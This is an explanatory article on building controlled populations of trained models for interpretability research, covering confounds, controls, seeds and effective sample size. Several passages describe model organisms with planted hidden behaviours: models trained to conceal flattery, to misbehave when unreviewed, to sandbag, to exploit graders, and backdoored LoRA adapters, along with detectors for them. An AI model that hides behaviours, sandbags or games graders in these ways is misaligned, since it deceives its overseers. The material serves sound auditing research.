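# Designing controlled populations of trained models as datasets for interpretability research

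## What a model population is and why interpretability needs one

In interpretability research, a model population is a set of trained neural networks that researchers make or collect to study together, with each network counting as one data point. Interpretability is the effort to examine a network's internals to find out what it has learned. Developers design the training process instead of writing a network's abilities by hand, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

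Most interpretability research looks at one network at a time. According to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), most analysis of circuits (groups of components that together carry out some task) covers a single model, and often a single saved copy of it. Suppose a researcher trains a small language model to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters, then passes it to a colleague, whose tool for reading model internals turns up the word "submarine". This result from one network can't show whether the tool would work on ordinary models. A short, intense course of training on submarines may leave a far stronger mark than anything a model learns in the ordinary way, and the tool may be good only at detecting such marks.

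In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built this model and others with different quirks. They used seven training methods to plant each quirk, and how well their tools worked depended strongly on the method. They needed many networks whose histories they controlled to learn this.

### Weights, activations and training runs

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and once training ends they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. A language model uses the same weights to process a recipe and a contract, but its activations differ.

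Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on some data. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times with the same procedure but different seeds, so that only the starting weights and the order of the training examples varied. They also released 28 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved earlier in training) from each of five runs.

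Generating factors are the things a population's builder sets or varies, such as seed, data, learning rate and architecture. A model zoo is a population published with a record of its training settings and measured properties. *Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) presents one with 50,360 distinct image classifiers.

Large models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on broad data. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a narrower dataset, and may change all the weights or only some. A backbone is a pretrained part that several models share, and it is frozen if its weights stay fixed while training adjusts a smaller part.

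The most common "something smaller" is a LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Take one weight matrix W₀ of the pretrained model, with d rows and k columns. Its adapted version is

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only B and A. (In practice a constant also scales the product BA.) The saving is large. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-2 update to it holds 49,152. B starts out as all zeros, so BA is zero too and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of its parent. A builder who trains a hundred adapters on one frozen backbone therefore knows where every difference among the hundred models lies. Models that descend from the same starting weights in this way, or through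 ordinary fine-tuning, form a model family.

### The order of hidden units is arbitrary

One might hope to compare two networks by lining up their weights and subtracting. This fails even for tiny networks. Consider one with a single input x and two hidden units, the intermediate steps between input and output:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂)

Here σ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the first unit has w = 2, b = 0, a = 3, and the second has w = −1, b = 1, a = 5. At x = 0.5 the units produce 1 and 0.5, so the output is 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 5.5. Swapping the units gives 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 1, which is also 5.5. The two networks have the same output at every other x too, because the order of a sum makes no difference. But their lists of weights, (2, 0, 3, −1, 1, 5) and (−1, 1, 5, 2, 0, 3), differ in every position.

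This is permutation symmetry, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with ten hidden units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and real layers have thousands of units. Some rescalings also leave the function unchanged, such as doubling w₁ and b₁ while halving a₁ in the example above, or doubling B while halving A in a LoRA adapter.

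The same holds for larger components. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the position of an attention head (a component that moves information between words) within its layer is arbitrary. We have no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data.

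A tool that takes in raw weights from independently trained networks must handle differences, such as the order of hidden units, that don't affect what the networks compute. One solution is to design the tool so that its prediction stays the same when the hidden units are shuffled, as *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) does. Another is to study a single model family. Its members inherit the same ordering from their common parent, so comparing their weights position by position is meaningful, at least initially.

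### Training data or test set

Researchers put populations to two quite different uses.

One use of a model population is to train a meta-model, which takes in another model's weights or activations and predicts some property of that model. Each training example pairs a network with the correct value of that property. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* how researchers came to treat trained weights as data, much like images or text.

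Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, use the same kind of pairs to train an adapter that closely resembles a meta-model. They fine-tune one language model M into many models Mᵢ, each with a known behaviour bᵢ. They then train a single LoRA adapter across all of them, so that adding it to any Mᵢ leads the model to describe bᵢ when asked. The important test is whether the adapter also works on fine-tuned models it was not trained on.

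The other use is to test existing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* for this purpose. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the model seldom discloses when asked. An automated investigator uses a tool to examine a model, then guesses the planted behaviour. Earlier work had offered only a handful of such models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think this limited any general conclusion about auditing techniques.

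An interpretability tool can be tested on a large population of models but trained on only one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained each of their tools on about a million examples, but all of these came from the activations of one base model, so they sampled only one network. They then tested the tools on fine-tuned variants, including 20 models that each concealed a different secret word.

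### Why the model is the unit of evidence

In both uses, the sample size is the number of models. Suppose a researcher has one model with a planted behaviour and one without, runs 10,000 prompts through each, and trains a classifier that sorts the 20,000 resulting activations perfectly by model. This is one comparison between two networks. They may also differ in seed, data order or length of training, and the classifier could be relying on any of these differences. Adding prompts only measures the same two networks more precisely.

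Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, which is one particular trained network, from the procedure that produced it. Interpretability claims are usually meant to hold for more than one artifact. But an earlier paper, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), found that changing only the seed changed, on average, 40 to 60 percent of the units that mattered most to a model's decisions, so an explanation that names those units explains only one artifact.

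Checkpoints do not fix the problem, because all the checkpoints of a run share their starting weights and data order, and neighbouring ones can be nearly identical. Schürholt and colleagues saved 51 checkpoints for most of their runs, and they kept all the checkpoints of a run together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise a meta-model could score well on the test by recognising a run from its training data. Repeated trials do not fix the problem either. Sheshadri and colleagues run their investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, which makes the estimate for that model less noisy but leaves the number of models at 56.

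Counting models also commits a researcher to a view about what is noise. Biderman and colleagues observe that when researchers average a finding over seeds, they implicitly treat the details specific to each seed as not part of the explanation. That choice is often sensible, and the builder of a population makes it when deciding which generating factors to vary.

### The tools

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its weights or activations. Six white-box tools come up repeatedly.

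- A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, so a successful probe does not show that the network itself uses the information.
- The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and applies the network's own final step to them, the one that turns activations into scores for possible next words. The result is a list of words that the network is leaning towards at that depth, and a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for the way representations change between layers.
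- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then work out what an entry stands for, typically by looking at the texts on which it is active.
- Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it generates text, so that researchers can see how the output changes. They often get the vector by subtracting average activations under one condition from those under another.
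- An activation oracle is a language model trained to accept activation vectors as part of its input and to answer questions about them in ordinary language. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles still invent details, and that they can sometimes succeed merely by reconstructing the text behind the activations.
- Model diffing compares a model's internals with those of a reference model, usually its parent. It often works in combination with another tool, as when Szablewski and colleagues subtract the parent's activations from the fine-tuned model's and apply the logit lens to the difference.

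### Three kinds of label

To train or test any of these tools on a population, researchers need a correct answer for each model. The answer can be a recorded training setting, a planted property or a measured behaviour. One *AuditBench* model, for example, has all three. Its recorded settings include a rank-64 adapter and a learning rate of 0.00002. Its planted property is a tendency to flatter, and its measured behaviour is the share of 50 test scenarios in which an automated judge rates its flattery at least 5 out of 10.

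A recorded setting is almost never wrong, since the builder entered it, but it may have little to do with what the network learned. Recovering the learning rate from the weights is interesting because it shows that training leaves traces there, but few people audit a model to find out its learning rate.

Measured labels are closer to what people care about, but they depend on how they are measured. A different set of prompts or a different judge may give a different number. The exceptions are quantities that researchers can compute from the weights alone. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues use one, an upper bound on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

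Builders who plant a property in a model know what they planted, but they still have to check whether the model learned it. Planted labels therefore depend on a measured one, the expression rate, which is the share of relevant prompts on which the model shows the behaviour. The planted label can also be incomplete. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model that had acquired, by generalisation, a behaviour that its builders never trained into it directly. If a tool reports something that is not on the builders' list of planted properties, the tool may be wrong or the list may be incomplete. A clean control, which goes through the same procedure without the planted property, helps separate the property's effects from the procedure's.

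### The populations to compare

The way builders make a population determines which labels it can offer and what else varies with those labels. Networks trained from scratch with different seeds and settings share no weights, and their labels are mostly recorded settings and measured performance. They also tend to be small. The smallest in the zoo of Schürholt and colleagues have about 2,500 parameters. Builders can work with much larger networks by using partial retraining or frozen backbones, but the resulting models are less independent because they share most of their weights.

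In test suites such as *AuditBench*, the builder also knows the right answer in advance. Other populations hold the planted behaviour fixed and change only how it is planted. Szablewski and colleagues used this design to separate how well a tool works from how easy its target is to find. Some researchers study behaviours that nobody planted, in models trained for other purposes. Interpretability tools are ultimately meant for these cases, but there is no known right answer to check the results against.

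## Statistical design: how many models, how varied, and what to hold fixed

Suppose a researcher plants a behaviour in 50 copies of a language model and compares them with 50 clean copies left over from a colleague's project. The planted models were trained at a learning rate of 0.0002 and the clean ones at 0.0001. The learning rate scales every training step, so the planted models have moved further from the model they all started from. Say the total change in weights, in some unit, is between 1.8 and 2.2 for the planted models and between 0.9 and 1.1 for the clean ones. A detector that measures only this change, with a threshold of 1.5, classifies all 100 models correctly.

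When models with a planted property are also trained at a different learning rate from those without it, the learning rate is a confound. A tool could score 100 percent by detecting the learning rate instead of the property, even if the planting had failed in every model. Testing on held-out models would not expose the mistake, because they differ in learning rate too. Training 1,000 models in the same way would not expose it either.

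Careful studies also contain confounds. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train their *AuditBench* models not to admit to their behaviours, one at a learning rate of 0.00002 and the other at 0.00001. If one set is harder to audit, either the method or the learning rate could be responsible. Subject matter can also be a confound. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one test model had learned to exploit its grader, and almost all of its extra training concerned grading. A detector that reacts to this model may be detecting a disposition to cheat or only the effects of heavy training on one subject.

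### Remedies and what they cost

The researcher could randomise by flipping a coin to choose each model's learning rate. This works well with 100 models, but with four planted and four clean models, there is about a one in five chance that at least three of the planted models get one rate while at least three of the clean ones get the other. Randomising also leaves the variation due to learning rate in the data as noise, so the researcher needs more models to see a real effect. The researcher also needs to shuffle the order of the work. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against running all the baseline trials in the morning and all the trials of the new method in the afternoon, since machines and software drift.

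Matching means giving both groups the same learning rate. It requires no extra models, but the result then holds for that one rate. Matching on one factor can also make another differ. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted learning rate and data volume to get similar expression rates from their training methods, so these two settings now differ between methods. Two models that express a behaviour equally often can also differ in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose in *How to train your model organism* that builders also check whether a model with a planted behaviour has kept its general abilities and whether its outputs and activations still look natural.

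In a blocked design, the researcher trains one planted and one clean model for each learning rate or seed, and analyses the difference within each pair. If scores have variance s² and the two members of a pair have correlation c, the difference between them has variance 2s²(1 − c). At c = 0.75, that is a quarter of the variance for uncorrelated models, so a quarter as many pairs give the same precision. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two architectures this way, with both trained on the same 30 seeds. But pairing helps little if c is close to zero, which may happen when the same seed number produces quite different starting weights in two architectures.

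Crossing the factors means training a model for every combination of their levels. Only this shows whether the effect of one factor depends on another, for example whether a probe works only at low learning rates. The number of models multiplies with each added factor, so five factors at three levels each require 243 models, before any repeats.

### Clean controls

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why a population needs clean controls. They trained five models that misbehave only when their instructions suggest that nobody will review the output. One of them then stops warning users about obvious dangers, while its control always gives the warning. They tried ten kinds of prompting attack on the five models and their five controls, and both groups showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates,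 so without the controls, every bad response from the five models would have looked like a detection.

Their own method retrains a small fraction of a model's weights on blatant examples of a behaviour, and the planted models picked the behaviour up faster than their controls did. For seven *AuditBench* models, they compared each with its original parent. This is a weaker control because the parent had none of the extra training, so some of the difference may come from fine-tuning in general. Their comparison of the five planted models with one another is more convincing because all five had been fine-tuned. When only 5 percent of the weights could change, four of the five recovered nearly all of their own behaviour, but not the others' behaviours.

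A good control also copies the planted model's irrelevant quirks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team built models that deliberately underperform, one of which also overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. The team gave a benign model the same two habits so that auditors could not treat odd behavior as evidence of sandbagging. They also built this benign model on a different base from the underperforming ones, so that the base would not reveal which models were benign. Taken alone, this choice seems to have the opposite effect, because if every underperforming model comes from one family, a model from any other family must be benign. To avoid this, both kinds of model need to appear in both families.

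Researchers tend to train too few clean models as controls. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one measure of weight size perfectly separated tampered adapters from four clean ones on a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, but did little better than guessing on a 7-billion-parameter one, where the seed affected the measure more than the tampering did. Four clean models are too few to show that a detector is safe to use, because a detector that raises false alarms on 53 percent of clean models still has a 5 percent chance of raising none on four. The false-alarm rate also depends on which clean models one picks. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that a detector tested on 48 clean image classifiers raised false alarms on 41.7 percent of those with ten classes and 8.3 percent of those with many more.

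### Hold out whole levels

Researchers usually test a detector on models that they kept out of its training. If they choose those models at random, each one will closely resemble some models in the training set. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a detector of tampered adapters for each of three base models and reached 100 percent accuracy on 100 held-out adapters per base. The held-out adapters came from new seeds, but the training set included the same kinds of tampering and the same ordinary training tasks. The result therefore doesn't show whether the detectors would catch an unfamiliar attack, which is what a person screening downloads would care about.

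To test whether a method works on new kinds of model, researchers have to hold out whole levels of a factor: every model with a certain behaviour, every model made by a certain recipe, or every model from a certain family. Otherwise a classifier can learn to recognise the group instead of the property being studied, which is also the reason to keep the checkpoints of one run together. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) describes the same problem in medicine, where a classifier learns to recognise patients instead of their disease. For adapters, holding out a family would probably be the hardest test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the weight statistics of adapters had an average similarity of 0.32 when the adapters shared a base model and −0.15 when they did not, on a scale from −1 to 1.

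A test on one held-out behaviour counts, for most purposes, as a single observation, however many models share that behaviour. Researchers can partly address this limitation by holding out each behaviour in turn.

Variety among the models matters too, because tools tested on a uniform population look more effective than they would on a varied one. According to *Hyper-Representations* (2024), networks that differ only in seed develop so similarly that simple statistics of their weights predict their properties well, and prediction is hardest when seeds and settings vary together.

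### Why related models count for less

Suppose a population has F behaviours with m models each, and a tool gets a score on every model. Treat each score as an overall average, plus an effect that all models with the same behaviour share, plus a deviation peculiar to the one model. Call the variance of the shared effects s_b² and the variance of the individual deviations s_w². The average score over the population then has variance

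Var(mean) = s_b²/F + s_w²/(Fm)

The first term has only F in the denominator, because m models with the same behaviour contribute one draw of its effect between them. Now define r, the correlation between two models in the same group:

r = s_b²/(s_b² + s_w²)

Doctors' patients give rise to the same ratio in medical trials, as in *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*. Write s² for the total variance, so that s_b² = rs² and s_w² = (1 − r)s². Substituting gives

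Var(mean) = (s²/(Fm)) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With Fm unrelated models, the variance would be s²/(Fm). The related models are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of unrelated ones:

effective number = Fm/(1 + (m − 1)r)

*AuditBench* has 14 behaviours with 4 models each. At r = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, its 56 models are worth 56/2.5, or about 22. If r were 0 they would be worth all 56, and if r were 1 they would be worth 14. The same formula shows how best to spend a budget, still at r = 0.5:

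| Behaviours | Models per behaviour | Total models | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 56 | 22 |
| 14 | 8 | 112 | 25 |
| 28 | 2 | 56 | 37 |
| 56 | 1 | 56 | 56 |

Doubling the number of models per behaviour barely increases the effective number of models, which can never exceed F/r = 28 with 14 behaviours. The methodology guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise treats the number of groups as usually more important than their size. Adding a behaviour is harder than adding a seed, though, because it requires new data and a new way to measure the behaviour, while another seed requires only computing time.

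In education research, most values of r lie between 0 and 0.2, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, but we have no reason to expect the same of language models. The limited evidence in *AuditBench* suggests a higher r. With ordinary chat access alone, the automated investigator identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in 17 of 64. Even a small r can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to test prompts written from templates. With 25 prompts per template and r = 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29 percent of the number of prompts.

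All this assumes that the claim is about behaviours in general. If a researcher only wants to know how a tool performs on these 14 behaviours, the first term of the variance disappears and the relatedness is not a problem. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) argues that researchers cannot make this choice from the data alone. The choice depends on whether the population of interest contains groups that the sample lacks.

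### What the formula leaves out

The four models for each *AuditBench* behaviour are not interchangeable. Each comes from a different recipe, and the same four recipes recur across all 14 behaviours. Models with different behaviours are therefore related as well. If the recipes stand in for all the recipes somebody might have used, the variance needs another term, s_t²/4, where s_t² is the variance between recipes. Suppose behaviours account for 40 percent of the total variance, recipes for 20 percent, and everything else for the remaining 40. Then the variance of the mean is

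s² × (0.4/14 + 0.2/4 + 0.4/56) = 0.086s²

and the 56 models are worth about 12. Most of the uncertainty now comes from having only four recipes. The base model is worse still, since the main *AuditBench* results use just one, and nobody can estimate the variation between bases from a single base.

However, the formula understates the precision of comparisons between tools. If a researcher tries two tools on the same 56 models, the difficulty of a behaviour that is hard for both cancels out when their scores are subtracted. Models that share a behaviour therefore work well as blocks in a comparison, even though each counts for less in an average.

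Repeated runs on one model add a third term, s_e²/(Fmk), where k is the number of runs per model and s_e² is the variance between runs. Increasing k shrinks only this term. For example, a tool might succeed half the time on average, with behaviours and individual models each contributing a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 14 behaviours and 4 models per behaviour, the standard error of the average success rate is then 8.1 points with one run per model, 6.1 points with 16 runs, and 6.0 points with infinitely many.

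Researchers can estimate these components. *Memory or a Clock?* separates the variance due to seeds, test items, some items being easier for some seeds than for others, and repeat runs. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, do much the same with mixed-effects models, a kind of regression that treats some effects as random draws. Sellam and colleagues offer a simpler method, which is to redraw the seeds and test items many times from those available and measure how much the result changes.

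### A worked factorial plan

A plan that crosses 4 behaviours, 3 recipes, 2 base models and 3 seeds needs 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 planted models. Clean controls have no planted behaviour, so one for each combination of recipe, base model and seed adds 3 × 2 × 3 = 18, for a total of 90. This assumes that a single neutral dataset can serve as the control for all four behaviours. Kane and colleagues trained a separate control for each behaviour, which here would raise the total to 144.

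| Comparison | Models it rests on | The saving that destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| One recipe with another | 24 each, matched on behaviour, base and seed | One recipe per behaviour |
| One base with another | 36 each | A single base |
| Does the best recipe depend on the behaviour? | 6 in each of 12 combinations | One recipe per behaviour |
| Does the best recipe depend on the base? | 12 in each of 6 combinations | A single base |
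| How much do seeds matter on their own? | 3 in each of 24 combinations | A single seed |
| Planted with clean, same recipe and base | 12 with 3, in each of 6 combinations | No controls |

Cutting the seeds from three to one reduces the total from 90 to 30. The averages for recipes and bases can still be estimated, though less precisely. But if one recipe gives a strange result for one behaviour on one base, researchers can't tell whether another seed would have done the same. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Szablewski and colleagues shuffled the training data in three ways and found that their interpretability scores hardly changed, but they tested only one behaviour, on which their tools performed poorly anyway. In the 7-billion-parameter adapters mentioned above, the seed was the main source of variation in weight size. A sensible builder would train three seeds for a few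 combinations before deciding how many to use for the rest.

Keeping all the seeds but using a single base leaves 45 models, which can't support a claim that the ranking of recipes carries over to other bases. That is a serious loss, because Szablewski and colleagues found that the ranking sometimes changed with the base. The worst way to reduce the number of models is to plant each behaviour with a different recipe, because this recreates the confound described at the start of this section, even though the models look diverse.

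The full plan also allows tests on factor levels left out of training. A researcher can train a detector on three behaviours (54 planted models) and test it on the fourth (18 models), holding out each behaviour in turn. The clean controls have no planted behaviour, so the researcher has to split them between training and testing another way, for example by seed.

Even so, four behaviours are very few. At r = 0.5, with 18 models per behaviour, the 72 planted models provide only as much evidence about behaviours in general as 72/9.5, or fewer than 8, independent models. The *AuditBench* design is smaller but provides nearly three times as much of this evidence. The factorial plan is for finding out how recipes and bases affect a tool.

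### What would count as the same mechanism in two models?

So far the thing to generalise has been a score. Interpretability researchers also want to generalise mechanisms, and then it is less clear what a successful replication would look like. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two attention heads in layer 4 of a small model that link adjectives to their nouns. Since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, the claim in that exact form should not be expected to survive a change of seed. Trott proposes five axes along which some broader version of the claim might still hold:

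- Functional: components in both models do the same job, so that removing them changes behaviour in the same way.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Relational: they connect to other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

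Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for a claim of sameness, though the others strengthen it. What a population must include depends on which of these other axes is being tested. For example, finished models are enough to test a claim about position, but testing a claim about development requires checkpoints.

Trott tried the scheme on Pythia, an open family of language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. The study looked at about the simplest mechanism available, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all sizes, and their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Claims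 about when these heads form therefore carry over well between models, unlike claims about where they form. But Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not intervene to see what they contribute, so the one necessary axis remains untested.

All of this would still matter even if automated tools could soon map every new model from scratch. Trott argues that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how those maps differ. A stronger reason is that people can check such a tool only on models whose mechanisms they already know, so trusting it on a new model still requires generalising from one model to another.

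To test the functional axis, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, replace the activations of a few components with those from a different input and check whether the output changes to match that input. They look for the smallest set of components for which this works reliably. In 30 small recurrent networks trained to perfect accuracy on one task, the smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also tested language models on sentences like "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna". The smallest set had three attention heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture but different seeds.

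Models that behave the same can have different circuits, but a circuit with two heads may not be a different mechanism from one with three. The count depends on how reliable the replacement has to be. With the threshold at 95 percent, one model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, though its mechanism probably did not change twice.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, a criterion that does not count components. Sun and Toneva alter parts of one model that play no role in the task, which yields a variant that should still work in the same way. They then compare the original model's internal representations with those of the variant and those of a second model. If this comparison cannot tell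 the variant from the second model, the two models count as equivalent. The test separated all six hand-written algorithms on which they checked it, using 100 implementations of each and known right answers. On the task with the two names, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 against each other, Pythia models scored 0.92, and pairs across the two families scored 0.13, where 1 means indistinguishable. The method requires knowing which parts are irrelevant, and here it relied on circuits that other researchers had already worked out.

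These results are consistent with those of He and colleagues. Two programs can follow the same algorithm but divide it into different numbers of subroutines, and GPT-2 small and the models that need only two heads may be an example of this. Researchers who claim that a mechanism carries over from one model to another should say beforehand whether they mean the components or the procedure, since two models could share one but not the other.

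## Populations trained from scratch with different seeds and settings

A researcher can test whether a result holds beyond one network by training many networks from scratch and recording the seed and settings of each. How independent these networks are depends on how the researcher assigns the seeds.

Researchers first did this on a large scale with image classifiers, which can be small enough to train by the thousand. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 of them, with about 20,000 to 390,000 weights each. For 13,000 of these networks they drew every setting at random. The options were:

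- five image datasets
- four batch sizes
- three optimisers (rules for turning errors into weight changes)
- four activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each unit)
- four initialisation methods (ways of drawing the starting weights)
- training with or without altered copies of the images
- three choices for each of five features of the architecture

These options have 466,560 possible combinations, even without the learning rate, which was drawn from a continuous range. The sample covers less than 3 percent of them. Each initialisation method still occurs in about 3,250 networks, which is plenty for estimating its average effect. The sample is much less useful for testing whether a particular combination behaves oddly, since most combinations never occur.

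Eilertsen and colleagues then trained classifiers to recover the settings from the weights. On the remaining 3,000 networks, which share one architecture, the classifiers recovered five of six settings with fairly high accuracy and failed only on batch size. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5 percent of a typical network, contained information about most settings. The initialisation method was the easiest to detect, and on average it also had the most influence on a network's accuracy. A meta-model that seems to predict accuracy from weights may therefore be detecting the initialisation method. Random sampling can't remove this confound, because the initialisation method itself affects accuracy.

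Schürholt and colleagues used grids of settings in their 2022 zoos. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they crossed four initialisation methods, four activation functions, two optimisers, two learning rates, two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and two levels of dropout (switching off random units during training). They trained each of the 256 resulting settings with ten seeds in two separate zoos, one using seeds 1 to 10 for every setting and the other using fresh random seeds each time. A third MNIST zoo uses one setting with seeds 1 to 1,000.

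The collection contains 27 zoos. Of these, 24 come from building the same three zoos for each of eight pairings of dataset and architecture. The other three contain ResNet-18 models, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, and vary only the seed. Researchers can therefore use the collection to study how settings affect tiny networks, but not the larger ones.

### Counting networks and counting saved states

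The reported size of a zoo is often the number of saved states, not the number of networks. Eilertsen and colleagues saved each of their 16,000 networks 20 times during training, which gave 320,000 saved states. Schürholt and colleagues reported 3,844,360 saved states from 50,360 networks, or about 76 per network. About a third of those states come from sparsified twins, copies of the same networks with many weights removed.

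States from one run are closely related, so they add little to the effective number of models. If, for illustration, any two states of a run have a correlation of 0.9 on some score, then 76 states are equivalent to 76/(1 + 75 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent networks. The extra states are useful mainly for studying how a network develops.

Surveys can add to this confusion. Han and colleagues, for example, list the Eilertsen collection at 320,000 in the same column as zoos whose entries are separate networks. One of those zoos contains more than 1.4 million networks, each trained to reproduce a single picture. Populations of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are still much smaller.

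### How a fixed seed gives the answer away

One way to isolate the effect of settings is to use the same seed for every network. *Hyper-Representations* tested how this affects a population by building five zoos of MNIST classifiers, each network with 2,464 weights. The seed and initialisation method together determine a network's starting weights, so one can calculate how many distinct starting points each zoo contains.

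| Design | Settings | Networks, about | Starting points, about | Weight variance recovered in new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seed varies | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59% |
| Settings vary, all with seed 42 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 4 | 73% |
| Settings vary, a random seed for each | 1,152 | 1,152 | 1,152 | 37% |
| Settings vary, each with seeds 1 to 5 | 256 | 1,280 | 20 | 70% |
| Settings vary, five random seeds for each | 256 | 1,280 | 1,280 | 39% |

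The last column comes from a meta-model that compresses a network's weights into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild them. It rebuilt the weights of unseen networks about twice as well when the seeds recurred as when they were random.

All 1,152 networks use seed 42 and one of four initialisation methods, so they start from only four sets of initial weights, with 288 networks sharing each set. Training doesn't move the weights far enough to obscure these starting points, and the trained networks form visible clusters that share an initialisation method and an activation function. A predictor can therefore identify a new network's initialisation method from its cluster alone, without learning how the method affects weights in general. It will fail on a network that starts from any other initial weights.

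The variance of the weights shows the same thing. It was nearly equal in the zoo with one fixed seed (0.155) and the zoo with one random seed per setting (0.152). But within groups of models that share an initialisation method and activation function, it was 0.101 with the fixed seed and 0.164 with random seeds.

Schürholt and colleagues measured the size of the shortcut in their later MNIST zoos. They trained linear predictors on either the raw weights or summary statistics describing the spread of weights in each layer.

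| Predicted property, and what the predictor reads | Seeds 1 to 10 for every setting | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation method, raw weights | 94.3% correct | 42.6% correct |
| Initialisation method, summary statistics | 79.8% correct | 77.6% correct |
| Test accuracy, raw weights | R² = 0.67 | R² = −0.11 |
| Test accuracy, summary statistics | R² = 0.70 | R² = 0.69 |

With four initialisation methods, random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. R² is the share of variation that a predictor explains, and a negative value means the predictor does worse than always guessing the average. So the choice of seeds made a useless predictor of accuracy look respectable. It hardly affected the summary statistics, presumably because they discard the position of each weight and so can't be used to identify a starting point.

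Part of the gain from fixed seeds may come from the order of the hidden units rather than from a shortcut in the narrow sense. Two networks with the same starting weights begin with their hidden units in the same order, as members of a model family do. A network from outside the population will not share this order, so a predictor that depends on it will still perform worse than expected on such a network.

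Testing on held-out networks does not reveal the problem. Schürholt and colleagues kept the states of each run together when splitting the data, but the test networks in their fixed-seed zoos still start from the same 40 points as the training networks (ten seeds times four methods). A stricter test would hold out whole seeds, for example by training on seeds 1 to 8 and testing on 9 and 10.

*Hyper-Representations* concludes that repeating each setting with five seeds hinders shortcuts, but the evidence is weak when the same five seeds are used for every setting. The meta-model recovered 70 percent of the variance in that zoo, barely less than the 73 percent with a single seed. In the later zoos, which reused ten seeds, the figure was 94.3 percent. The important step is to avoid reusing seeds across settings.

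Training several networks with the same setting can also cause a problem, because they may land on opposite sides of the split between training and test data. Unterthiner and colleagues used one seed per setting in an earlier set of zoos to avoid this. A builder can address both problems by drawing new seeds for every setting and keeping all networks with the same setting on the same side of the split. Reusing seeds across settings is still useful in a blocked comparison, where a researcher wants to see how changing the activation function affects a network that starts from the same initial weights.

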